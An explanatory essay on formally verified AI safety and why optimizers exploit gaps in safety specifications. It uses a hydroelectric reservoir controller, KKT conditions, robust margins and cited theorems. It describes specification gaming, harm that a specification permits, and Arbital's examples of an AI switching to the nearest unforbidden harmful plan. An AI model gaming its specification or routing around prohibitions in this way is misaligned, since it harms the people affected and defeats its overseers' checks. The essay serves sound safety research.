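# Optimization within verified bounds and the gaming of incomplete safety specifications

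## What a proof of compliance guarantees and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers have long used it for microprocessors, compilers and flight software. Some AI researchers now propose it as a basis for AI safety, where a powerful AI system would act only when a proof shows that its output meets a formal safety specification.

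A safety specification covers only the harms that its writers thought of and could express in a mathematical model, which leaves out most of the world. An AI system that searches the permitted outputs for the highest profit or the lowest cost may therefore choose one that provably complies with the specification but still causes harm. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the letter of a specification in a way its writers did not intend.

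### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name and its standard architecture, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model.

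Under the paper's Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it, subject to conditions on each. The specification should encode the risks that society has decided to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a proof that the system meets the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. The world model should include all future effects of the system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification". Where feasible, it should be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows at least everything the real system can do.

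The condition on the world model is narrower than it first appears. If the specification concerns water levels, a model with no fish in it satisfies the definition. The paper states explicitly that the model need not be complete, and requiring completeness would be unreasonable because nobody can build a complete model of the world. As a result, though, whatever the specification omits tends to be missing from the model too.

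The argument for accepting these limits is that testing is weak. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, that estimate no longer applies. A proof covers every situation the model allows, including those no tester tried.

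### A reservoir controller

Suppose an AI system runs a hydroelectric dam. It picks the schedule of water releases over the next 30 days that earns the most from selling electricity. The safety specification requires that the month's peak water level have at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding 100 m. The world model treats the peak as the schedule's planned peak plus a random error from rain and inflow that no one can forecast. The error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m.

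Verifying a schedule takes one line of arithmetic. A normal variable has a 0.001 probability of being more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean, so a schedule meets the specification exactly when its planned peak is at most 100 − 3.09 = 96.91 m.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The reservoir specification would be at Level 3 of 7, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. A Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. The verifier would reach Level 9 of 10, which means it would give a sound bound on the probability of failure. In practice, a system is likely to combine a very strong verifier with a modest specification.

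### What the proof asserts

In the paper's formal version, a policy π is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modellers may not know which one is right. The specification ψ assigns each policy-model pair a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or bounds. For the reservoir, ψ(π, m) is the probability that the peak exceeds 100 m, and values up to 0.001 are acceptable.

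Three further symbols separate what the verifier checks from what people care about:

- S, the verified set, contains all the policies that the verifier accepts. For the reservoir these are the schedules with a planned peak of at most 96.91 m.
- U, the objective, is the quantity that the optimizer maximizes when it chooses within S. Here U is the month's revenue.
- H is the actual harm that follows when a policy runs in the real world. Nobody has written H down in full.

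For a schedule in S, the proof establishes that if the world behaves as m describes, the peak exceeds 100 m with probability at most 0.001. H does not appear in this statement. To conclude that a schedule in S does little harm, one must also assume that the specification and the model together capture harm well enough. The verifier cannot check this assumption, so people have to judge it.

One way to put H in the specification would be to define harm formally, and an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches how. It starts from a causal model in which each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and adds a default utility, the level that counts as normal in the context. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition is precise, but it needs inputs that are hard to supply. For the reservoir,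 someone would have to assign utilities to what happens to every household, farm and fishery along the river, and decide what each was entitled to expect. The paper calls its definition a starting point and concedes that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### The verifier permits, the optimizer picks

The verifier determines the set S, and something else picks one member of it. By design, the framework does not specify what that is. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the AI system that produced the output remains uninterpretable. Much of the approach's appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI.

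A schedule also gets the same verdict whether a cautious engineer drew it up or a search picked it from a billion candidates on revenue alone. How the schedule was chosen does matter for H. If nearly all schedules in S are harmless, the engineer's is probably harmless too. That inference fails for the schedule the search picked, because selecting for the highest revenue makes it an unusual member of S.

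The paper partly addresses this by requiring that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once the system has met the specification, it gains nothing by pushing further. This is enough only for a system with no aim except to comply. A useful controller also has a job, and more revenue is always better than less. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme on these lines, wanted policies with safety guarantees that also achieve high performance. So the pressure returns through U. The 2024 paper accepts the general point when it invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warns that specifications for strong optimizers may need to be highly accurate.

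### Four ways a compliant output can do harm

A policy can belong to S and still cause harm in four ways. In each of them the proof is valid.

- Permitted harm: the model can represent the harm, but the specification does not forbid it. The reservoir's planned level follows from its schedule of releases, so the releases are in the model. The specification puts no limit on how abruptly the controller may open the gates. A schedule that sends a sudden surge past a riverside campsite passes.
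- Error in the world model: the model contains the relevant quantity and gets it wrong. If the true standard deviation is 2 m, a schedule with a planned peak of 96.91 m exceeds 100 m with a probability of about 6 percent, some sixty times the proven bound.
- Omitted variable: the policy affects a quantity that the model does not contain. Water from the bottom of a deep reservoir can be very low in oxygen, which fish downstream need. With no term for oxygen in the model, nobody can even state this harm in the specification's language.
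- Harm outside the coverage: the guarantee extends over 30 days and allows one failure in a thousand. A schedule may leave the reservoir nearly full on day 30 with the snowmelt due on day 31. Or the one bad month in a thousand arrives, and the town floods without contradicting anything in the proof.

Each of these problems needs a different repair. Permitted harm requires a new clause in the specification, and a model error requires a corrected number or equation. An omitted variable must be added to the model before anyone can write a clause about it. Gaps in coverage require a longer horizon (the time that a guarantee covers) or a smaller risk budget (the probability of failure that it allows). Real cases can combine these problems. For example, if the modellers did not know about a leak in the dam wall that worsens at high water, the leak is an omitted variable that also makes the level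 forecasts wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting a proof's guarantee to account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy with a proof over n steps should satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 30 daily steps and an ε of 0.001, which would be excellent for a model of a river, this bound is about 0.97. That leaves up to a 3 percent chance that the proof does not apply, which is far larger than a risk budget of 0.1 percent. The formula also needs an ε that holds for whichever policy the optimizer picks.

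A proposed monitor would compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup controller when the two diverge. This would help against model errors that affect something the operators measure. It would do little against harm that the specification permits, because events would then unfold just as the model predicted.

People who verify software professionally recognize most of this list. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model, the security counterpart of a world model, may omit real attack paths. It adds that the hardware and software trusted without proof may rest on assumptions that fail in deployment. ARIA therefore sought an independent red team to attack each verified system during one week in every eight.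 The warning does not mention time or probability, presumably because a proof about a program usually covers all its possible runs.

The same document gives a rough idea of how much a proof can leave uncovered. Its proofs address attacks that work purely by sending data to running code, not phishing, other social engineering or supply-chain compromise. The call estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so by that estimate flawless software would still leave more than half the cost. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying chips.

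Evidence on the other side comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017. It built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Ammann (2026) recounts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert red teams could not break the software. Because red teams search for whatever a specification left out, their failure suggests that a specification for a narrow and well-understood system can be good enough to withstand skilled attackers. It is much less clear how far this carries over to an open-ended environment such as a river valley.

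### Faulty proof checkers

A bug in the proof checker is a separate problem. A faulty checker might accept a schedule with a planned peak of 98 m, even though the schedule has about a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit under the model. That schedule is not compliant, and the solution is to fix the software.

The prospects for this remedy are good. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one can take as little as a few hundred lines of human-written code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, so people can trust the checker without trusting or understanding the AI that found the proof. In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple argued that such a checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. He is right about the proof, but an AI system can validly prove that its output meets a specification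 that leaves out the harm in question. Ammann still counts proof checkers among the valuable targets for verification, since their soundness matters more once AI generates proofs at scale.

### The approach in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed specifications. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped working demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids would help persuade rival powers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

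Much of that plan has changed. In late 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million machine-learning strand, because general-purpose models were acquiring the necessary skills faster than expected, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who stays on as technical advisor. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and turns to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. It has also abandoned a planned second funding round for controllers of physical systems. Water operations remain on Ammann's list of possible applications, but a verified reservoir controller is less central to the programme than it was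 in 2024.

Proofs are taking less work to produce. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. By 2025, according to ARIA's call, off-the-shelf language models could write verified code from the specification alone for 82 percent of a benchmark's tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, but only 27 percent in the proof language Lean. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

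## Why optimizers settle at the edge of the verified set

The reservoir controller may choose any schedule with a planned peak of at most 96.91 m, and it will nearly always choose one that peaks at exactly 96.91 m. A fuller reservoir earns more because water that falls further generates more electricity, and because the controller can save water for days when electricity prices are high. As long as the planned peak is below the limit, raising it slightly is permitted and earns more, so the search continues until the peak reaches the limit.

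In optimization theory, a constraint is active when the chosen solution is exactly at its limit. Maximizing an objective usually makes at least one constraint active. An error in the world model can then cause a violation, even if the same error would be harmless for a solution well inside the limit.

### The linear case and the general case

In a linear program, the objective and all the limits are linear functions of the variables, so the permitted options form a region with flat faces and sharp corners. The objective rises at the same rate and in the same direction everywhere. From any interior point, one can improve the objective by moving in that direction to a face, then along that face to another, and so on. If the region is bounded, this process ends at a corner, or vertex, and no other point does better. Sometimes a whole edge or face is equally good, including its corners.

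With n variables, at least n limits are active at a vertex. Suppose the reservoir's daily revenue is that day's price times its release, and the only limits are a minimum and maximum daily release and a lowest and highest planned level. A 30-day schedule has 30 variables, one release per day, so at least 30 limits are active at a vertex. If the planned level reaches one of its limits on only two days, the other active limits are on releases, and the controller releases either the minimum or the maximum on at least 28 of the 30 days, which few engineers would plan by hand.

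Curved objectives and limits need a more general argument. *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimization, illustrates it by minimizing x₁ + x₂ inside a disk of radius √2. From any point strictly inside the disk, a short enough step in the direction that lowers the sum fastest stays inside, so no interior point can be the minimum. The solution is (−1, −1), on the rim, where every direction that lowers the sum leads out of the disk. In general, an interior point can be optimal only where the objective's gradient (the vector of its slopes) is zero.

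The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this reasoning to any number of limits. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951, and William Karush had derived them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939. To maximize U(x) subject to limits written as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, the solution must come with a number μᵢ for each limit, called its multiplier, such that:

- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i, so the solution respects all the limits.
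- ∇U(x) = Σ μᵢ∇gᵢ(x) with every μᵢ ≥ 0, so the direction in which the objective rises fastest is a combination of directions that lead out through the limits.
- μᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i, a condition known as complementary slackness.

Complementary slackness means that a limit with any slack has a multiplier of zero. If every limit has slack, all the multipliers are zero and the second condition reduces to ∇U(x) = 0. So if the objective still has a slope at the optimum, at least one limit is active. These conditions hold at a true optimum, for smooth functions and under mild technical assumptions. A search that ends early may stop short of the limit, and more computing time will tend to move it closer.

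Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that the multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the limit moves. If each extra metre of planned peak near the limit adds $100,000 to the month's revenue, the multiplier on the level limit is $100,000 per metre, which is what the operator would gain from a looser specification. In convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one, loosening the limit by a metre adds at most $100,000, and tightening it by a metre costs at least $100,000.

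### When the optimum stays inside

An optimum has slack if the best unconstrained option is already safe. In a drought, the reservoir may never get near 96.91 m whatever the controller does. Or the turbines may lose efficiency above 95 m, so revenue peaks there. In either case, the multiplier on the level limit is zero, and removing the limit would not change the schedule.

The optimum also stays below the limit if the objective penalizes closeness to it. For a planned peak of x metres, the operator could have the controller maximize 100,000x + w ln(96.91 − x), where the logarithm falls without bound as x approaches 96.91. Setting the derivative to zero gives 96.91 − x = w/100,000, so with w = 50,000 the planned peak is half a metre below the limit.

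*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar property for a learning algorithm. If the algorithm's estimates are accurate enough, then once the smallest margin to any constraint is small enough, the next update cannot reduce the product of the margins that are close to zero. One of these margins may still shrink if another grows to compensate, but the policy does not drift into the boundary.

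A penalty that replaces the limit altogether is riskier. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for detecting errors in optimization models written by language models, includes this substitution among those errors. Its example is a chemical plant where the stock in an intermediate tank must never fall below a safety line. If the code charges a fee for each unit of shortfall instead of forbidding it, and the fee is too small, the optimizer will let the tank run low whenever that saves money. The fee is too small if it is less than the multiplier. For the reservoir, any penalty below $100,000 per metre would make exceeding the limit profitable.

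### How errors affect a plan at the limit

Suppose the forecast error has a true standard deviation of 1.2 m instead of the model's 1 m. The optimizer's planned peak is then 2.58 standard deviations below the 100 m limit instead of 3.09. The chance of exceeding the limit rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent, five times what the specification allows.

A cautious engineer might have planned a peak of 94 m. Under the model, that schedule exceeds 100 m about once in a billion months. With the larger standard deviation, it does so about once in 3.5 million months. This nearly 300-fold increase is far greater than the increase at the edge, but the probability is still so far below the permitted 0.1 percent that the schedule would stay within the limit even if nobody knew about the error.

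With the correct standard deviation, the highest acceptable planned peak would be 100 − 3.09 × 1.2 = 96.29 m, so the verifier wrongly accepts schedules with peaks between 96.29 and 96.91 m. If engineers' schedules were spread evenly between 90 and 96.91 m, about 9 percent would fall in this 0.62 m range, whereas the optimizer's schedule always does. This happens even though the error is the same for every schedule. Where errors vary between options, the search also tends to select options that the model overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

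Some errors make a system too cautious instead. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a small simulation in which a planner had to avoid a forbidden disk and stay inside a square workspace. When the planner received noisy measurements of its distance to the limits, it stopped short of the goal because it inferred unsafe regions that did not exist. When it received exact distances but its motion model had an 80 percent error in speed, it planned a safe path and then broke the limits in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the second failure is what to expect from a verified system whose world model is wrong.

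### Optimized designs that fail under small errors

Small changes in a problem's data can make an optimal solution violate its constraints badly. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) solved 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, with standard software. They then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value.

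In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) examine one of these problems, PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as 8.598819. The weights probably describe real industrial processes, so nobody is likely to know them to more than three or four digits. In the worst case, errors of 0.01 percent in the weights lead to a 450 percent violation of the constraint.

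A small error can cause a violation because the solution sits at the limit, but the violation is this large because the solution also depends on a precise balance between very large quantities. For errors of one part in ten thousand to add up to 450 percent of 23.4, the terms in the sum must total about a million in absolute size and almost cancel. The reservoir has no such balance, so a 20 percent error in its standard deviation raises the risk only fivefold. In the 77 other NETLIB problems, no violation was as large as 50 percent, so extreme fragility is not the rule, though it is common enough to need checking.

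Two design problems in the same paper behave similarly. In one, the optimizer chose how strongly to amplify the signal from each of an antenna's 40 rings to minimize reception from unwanted directions. The optimal design cut unwanted reception to 0.018, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. When the amplification had random errors of at most 0.1 percent, unwanted reception ranged from 97 to 536 across 100 simulated antennas.

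The other is a truss, a frame of thin bars, which the optimizer made as rigid as possible against one specified load. A different load only 1 percent as large could deform it 17 times as much, by the paper's measure of compliance. Using material to resist forces missing from the model would not have improved the optimizer's result. Calculations with slightly altered data revealed all these failures before anyone built anything.

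### Safety margins

The standard remedy is to tighten the limit enough to cover the expected errors. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) applies this remedy to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans its next moves using a forecast. The paper tightens each constraint by a "back-off" to allow for model error, outside disturbances and errors in estimating the system's current state. If the back-offs are too small, the real system can break its limits, so the paper tests candidate sizes with a validation procedure that gives probabilistic bounds on compliance.

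In robust optimization, the designer specifies a set of possible values for the uncertain data and requires the solution to satisfy every constraint for all of them. The set determines the margin. A verifier can apply the same test to the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, which may return a set of distributions instead of one.

For the reservoir, the modellers might allow any standard deviation up to 1.5 m. The verifier would then accept planned peaks only up to 100 − 3.09 × 1.5, or about 95.36 m. The KKT argument applies to the new limit just as it did to the old one, so the optimizer plans a peak of exactly 95.36 m. But it now sits at the edge of the margin, and the margin absorbs the first part of any error. The chance of exceeding 100 m in a month is roughly:

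| Planned peak | True standard deviation 1 m | 1.2 m | 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.91 m (no margin) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 16 |
| 95.36 m (with margin) | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 94 m (cautious engineer) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 740 |

If the true standard deviation is 2 m, which is more than the margin was designed to cover, even the 95.36 m schedule has ten times the permitted risk.

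The margin lowers the planned peak by 1.55 m, which at $100,000 per metre costs about $155,000 a month, compared with about $291,000 for the cautious engineer's schedule. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) derives the same trade-off for reinforcement learning, where a larger safety margin reduces violations but also lowers reward. The paper uses a margin that shrinks as learning proceeds.

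Adding a safety margin often worsens the result only slightly. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the fragile NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1 percent, the objective never worsened by more than 1 percent. A robust version of the truss was only 0.24 percent less rigid under its design load and stayed almost as rigid under stray loads. The antenna lost more performance. Its best robust design let in 0.065 from unwanted directions, over three times as much as the fragile design did without errors, but this rose only to about 0.07 with amplification errors of 2 percent. Such a loss may be hard to accept, because the fragile design looks better in every calculation that leaves out the errors.

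The protection a margin gives also depends on the distribution of the errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that for normally distributed errors, a margin of Ω standard deviations limits the probability of failure to exp(−Ω²/2), which is below one in a million for Ω = 5.24. They warn that this approach is valid only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and extreme values are very rare. Floods may not meet that condition. Suppose the reservoir's forecast error still had a standard deviation of 1 m but followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has many more extreme values. The 96.91 m schedule would then exceed 100 m about 0.6 percent of the time. The 94 m schedule would exceed it about once in a thousand months instead of once in a billion, which is only just within the specification.

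### Edge instantiation

A margin on the water level does not restrict quantities that have no limit. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. The article proposes that for most goals people might try to formalize, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme that people would find strange. Its best-known example is an AI system whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible. More faces fit if they are smaller, so the highest-scoring solution fills space with microscopic smiley faces.

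The reservoir partly supports Russell's observation. The planned level goes to its limit, as the KKT conditions predict, but a full reservoir is not unusual. The releases are a better example, because in the linear version the controller runs at its minimum or maximum on almost every day, although nobody asked for abrupt changes. But a variable goes to an extreme only if the objective depends on it, directly or indirectly, and otherwise it could end up at any value. Fish downstream are at risk because the most profitable releases also change the water they live in.

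Arbital also argues that the problem resists patches, because forbidding one extreme moves the maximum to another. In its example, an AI system told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kg of material, it builds other machines that do the flooding. Similarly, if engineers limited how fast the reservoir's gates may open, the controller would open them at exactly the fastest permitted rate. But this patch works if the engineers choose a safe rate, because the controller can choose only 30 numbers and experts can examine what each of them affects. The argument is stronger for a system with a wide range of actions, some of which its designers have never considered. Yudkowsky's hypothesis concerns such systems and assumes that human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full.

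## Harm that the specification permits

The surge past the riverside campsite is a permitted harm because the world model can represent it but the specification does not forbid it. Suppose campers are in danger whenever the release rises by more than 150 m³/s from one day to the next. The verifier still accepts a schedule that raises it from 50 to 400 m³/s overnight.

Let h(π, m) be a harmful quantity calculated from the model m under a policy π, and let c be the largest value people would accept. The policy causes permitted harm if the verifier accepts it and h(π, m) is greater than c. Here h is the largest daily rise and c is 150 m³/s. Adding the clause h(π, m) ≤ c fixes the specification.

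### From omission to harm

The argument that an optimizer will cause permitted harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The specification omits some harm that the model could represent.
2. Causing that harm raises the objective, or frees resources that can raise it.
3. The optimizer can find an option that causes the harm in this way.
4. Therefore, the optimizer picks such an option.

The specification for a system that acts in an open environment almost certainly omits something. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a specification would need to omit nothing dangerous. In their model, a designer fixes an objective over outcomes, and a highly capable agent then maximizes it. For the expected result to stay above a safety threshold V†, the objective must contain at least (1/p) × D bits of information about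 what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between V† and a baseline close to what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve, and it measures how far apart the two are when treated as probabilities. Roughly, D is the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and the objective must pick out 1/p safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

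The size of this bound depends heavily on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and a p of one in a billion, it is only about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent because they treat an outcome as a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need descriptions of millions or billions of them. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but anyone who knows that flooding one town is bad can infer the same about the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the bound stays large if a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. Both theorems concern objectives that score only outcomes. A specification can also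 restrict actions, and a limit on how fast the gates open takes only a few bytes. The paper's simpler observation that designers can usually patch any one failure after they identify it, but cannot list all possible failures in advance, applies better to safety specifications than the theorems do.

The premise that harm improves the objective varies most from case to case. Suppose each m³/s released for a day earns $1,000 on ordinary days and $1,500 during a week of high prices, and the reservoir holds just enough water to release the maximum of 400 m³/s all that week. The controller releases 50 m³/s until the week begins and then jumps to 400. If a clause limited rises to 150 m³/s, the best plan would be to release 150 on the last ordinary day, 300 on the first expensive day and 400 after that. This plan would sell 100 m³/s of one day's water at the lower price, so it would earn $50,000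 less than the jump that endangers the campers.

Some other harms that the specification permits would not increase power output. Opening the spillway would also send a surge past the campsite, but that water bypasses the turbines, so the controller avoids the surge even though no clause forbids it.

If prices were the same every day, all schedules with the same total release would earn the same in the linear version. The objective would neither favor nor penalize schedules that endanger the campers, so the result would depend on the software. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the permitted region, would still return a schedule with abrupt jumps. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution through the middle of the region, would tend to return steady releases. So optimizing such an objective often causes no harm, but it can still produce a dangerous schedule.

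An optimizer must also be able to find the harmful option. A solver can do this in a fraction of a second for a linear program with 30 variables, while a weak search over a large space might miss it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in an incomplete criterion without needing to deceive anyone. Greater capability makes no difference, though, if exploiting the gap does not improve the optimizer's objective.

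The conclusion also requires the harmful option to beat every harmless one, because an optimizer picks the best option. This is more likely to happen when a specification has many gaps. If it omits 20 harms, and causing each one independently has a 10 percent chance of beating every harmless option, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent.

### When everything draws on the same resources

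In some settings, harming whatever an objective leaves out always helps to increase that objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, and people want more of each one. The attributes compete for limited resources. A function C measures the resources a state uses. It strictly increases with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

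Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the objective, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. The state would therefore not be optimal.

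The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum is about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens for every other pair of attributes.

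A verified system has a specification as well as an objective. The reservoir's objective leaves out nearly everything except revenue, and the specification is supposed to protect the rest. In this model, a clause that sets a floor under an attribute raises its lowest possible value. The proof still works, so among the attributes that don't affect revenue, the optimum puts each protected one at its floor and each unprotected one at its physical minimum.

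A specification could in principle require the system to leave every attribute outside the objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the objective would then be a gain in total value, provided the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. They concede that this requirement is hard to implement when there are many attributes and nobody has a complete list of them.

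Driving an attribute to its minimum may not be a disaster, so the paper adds a second theorem. Its condition is that, for any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The theorem shows that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough.

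In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth illustrates why that proviso matters with an example that has two attributes, x and y, neither of which can be negative. Total value is x + y and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimizer that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both attributes start at 3, total value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Total value can't fall any further because y can't go below zero. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition fails for any measure of value that has a worst possible level, although optimization can plainly do harm in such cases.

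Neth proposes a more useful condition. Suppose some attribute missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Then Theorem 1 implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Engineers can test each unprotected attribute by asking what would happen at its physical limit. If the dam's outlets could pass at most 120 m³/s, no schedule could raise the release by 150 m³/s, and omitting the clause about surges would do no harm.

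### Objectives that are almost right

A natural hope is that an objective or a specification with very few errors will be safe enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a low error rate cannot guarantee this. They define an optimizer by what it achieves, so the definition covers any method of search. It takes a target function g, an initial probability distribution over states of the world and a number k that represents its power, and it returns a new distribution with these properties:

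- At k = 0, the distribution does not change.
- As k increases, the expected value of g never falls.
- As k goes to infinity, the probability that g exceeds any level below its highest possible value approaches 1, and the expected value of g approaches that highest value.

For example, a Boltzmann optimizer multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states where g is highest. A target is catastrophic if every such optimizer drives human value to its minimum as k goes to infinity, starting from any initial distribution that gives every state nonzero probability.

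Theorem 5.1 of the paper concerns a world whose state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. Human value and the agent's target are both continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that they differ by more than a tolerance α on less than a fraction β of sampled states. However small α and β are, some target passes this test and is still catastrophic. One such target matches the human value function except for a very thin spike at the worst state, which makes the target highest where human value is lowest. Random samples almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimizer finds it.

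The theorem shows that such targets exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked target as not particularly natural. The result also applies only in the limit of unlimited optimizing power.

A verified controller has a related problem, even without a spike. Its specification might classify all but a tiny fraction of schedules correctly, but the mistakes matter if the wrongly accepted schedules are the ones that earn the most. Tests on random schedules would rarely reveal these mistakes. A schedule that runs at the minimum or maximum on at least 28 of 30 days would almost never appear in a random sample, but the linear optimizer picks schedules of this kind.

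Theorem 6.1 in the paper assumes that attributes are bounded and covers an objective that includes every attribute people care about but weighs them differently than people do. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Such an objective can reduce human value to a given level η or lower, whatever optimizer pursues it, if and only if at least one efficient state is worth η or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

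The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so the theorem also supports the use of specifications. If a specification sets floors that exclude every efficient state worth η or less, optimizing an objective that rises with every attribute cannot push human value that low. The specification needs a floor for each attribute whose loss would be that bad, but it does not need to get the tradeoffs between attributes right.

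### Patching one harm at a time

When engineers notice a permitted harm, they will forbid it, and the optimizer will then pick the best remaining option. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that this will often be a close variant of the forbidden one. In its example, an AI that maximizes human happiness plans to give people heroin. As the programmers forbid each plan, the AI switches to giving them cocaine, then a new drug that is not on the list of forbidden drugs, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

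One can prove a version of this for a convex problem that stays convex after the engineers add a clause. If the old optimum earned more than anything the new clause permits, the new optimum must lie at the clause's limit, as the reservoir's rise from 150 to 300 m³/s does. Otherwise the optimizer could earn more by moving slightly back towards the old optimum while staying within the rules. In more complicated problems, the new optimum may be far from the old one, so "nearest" describes a tendency.

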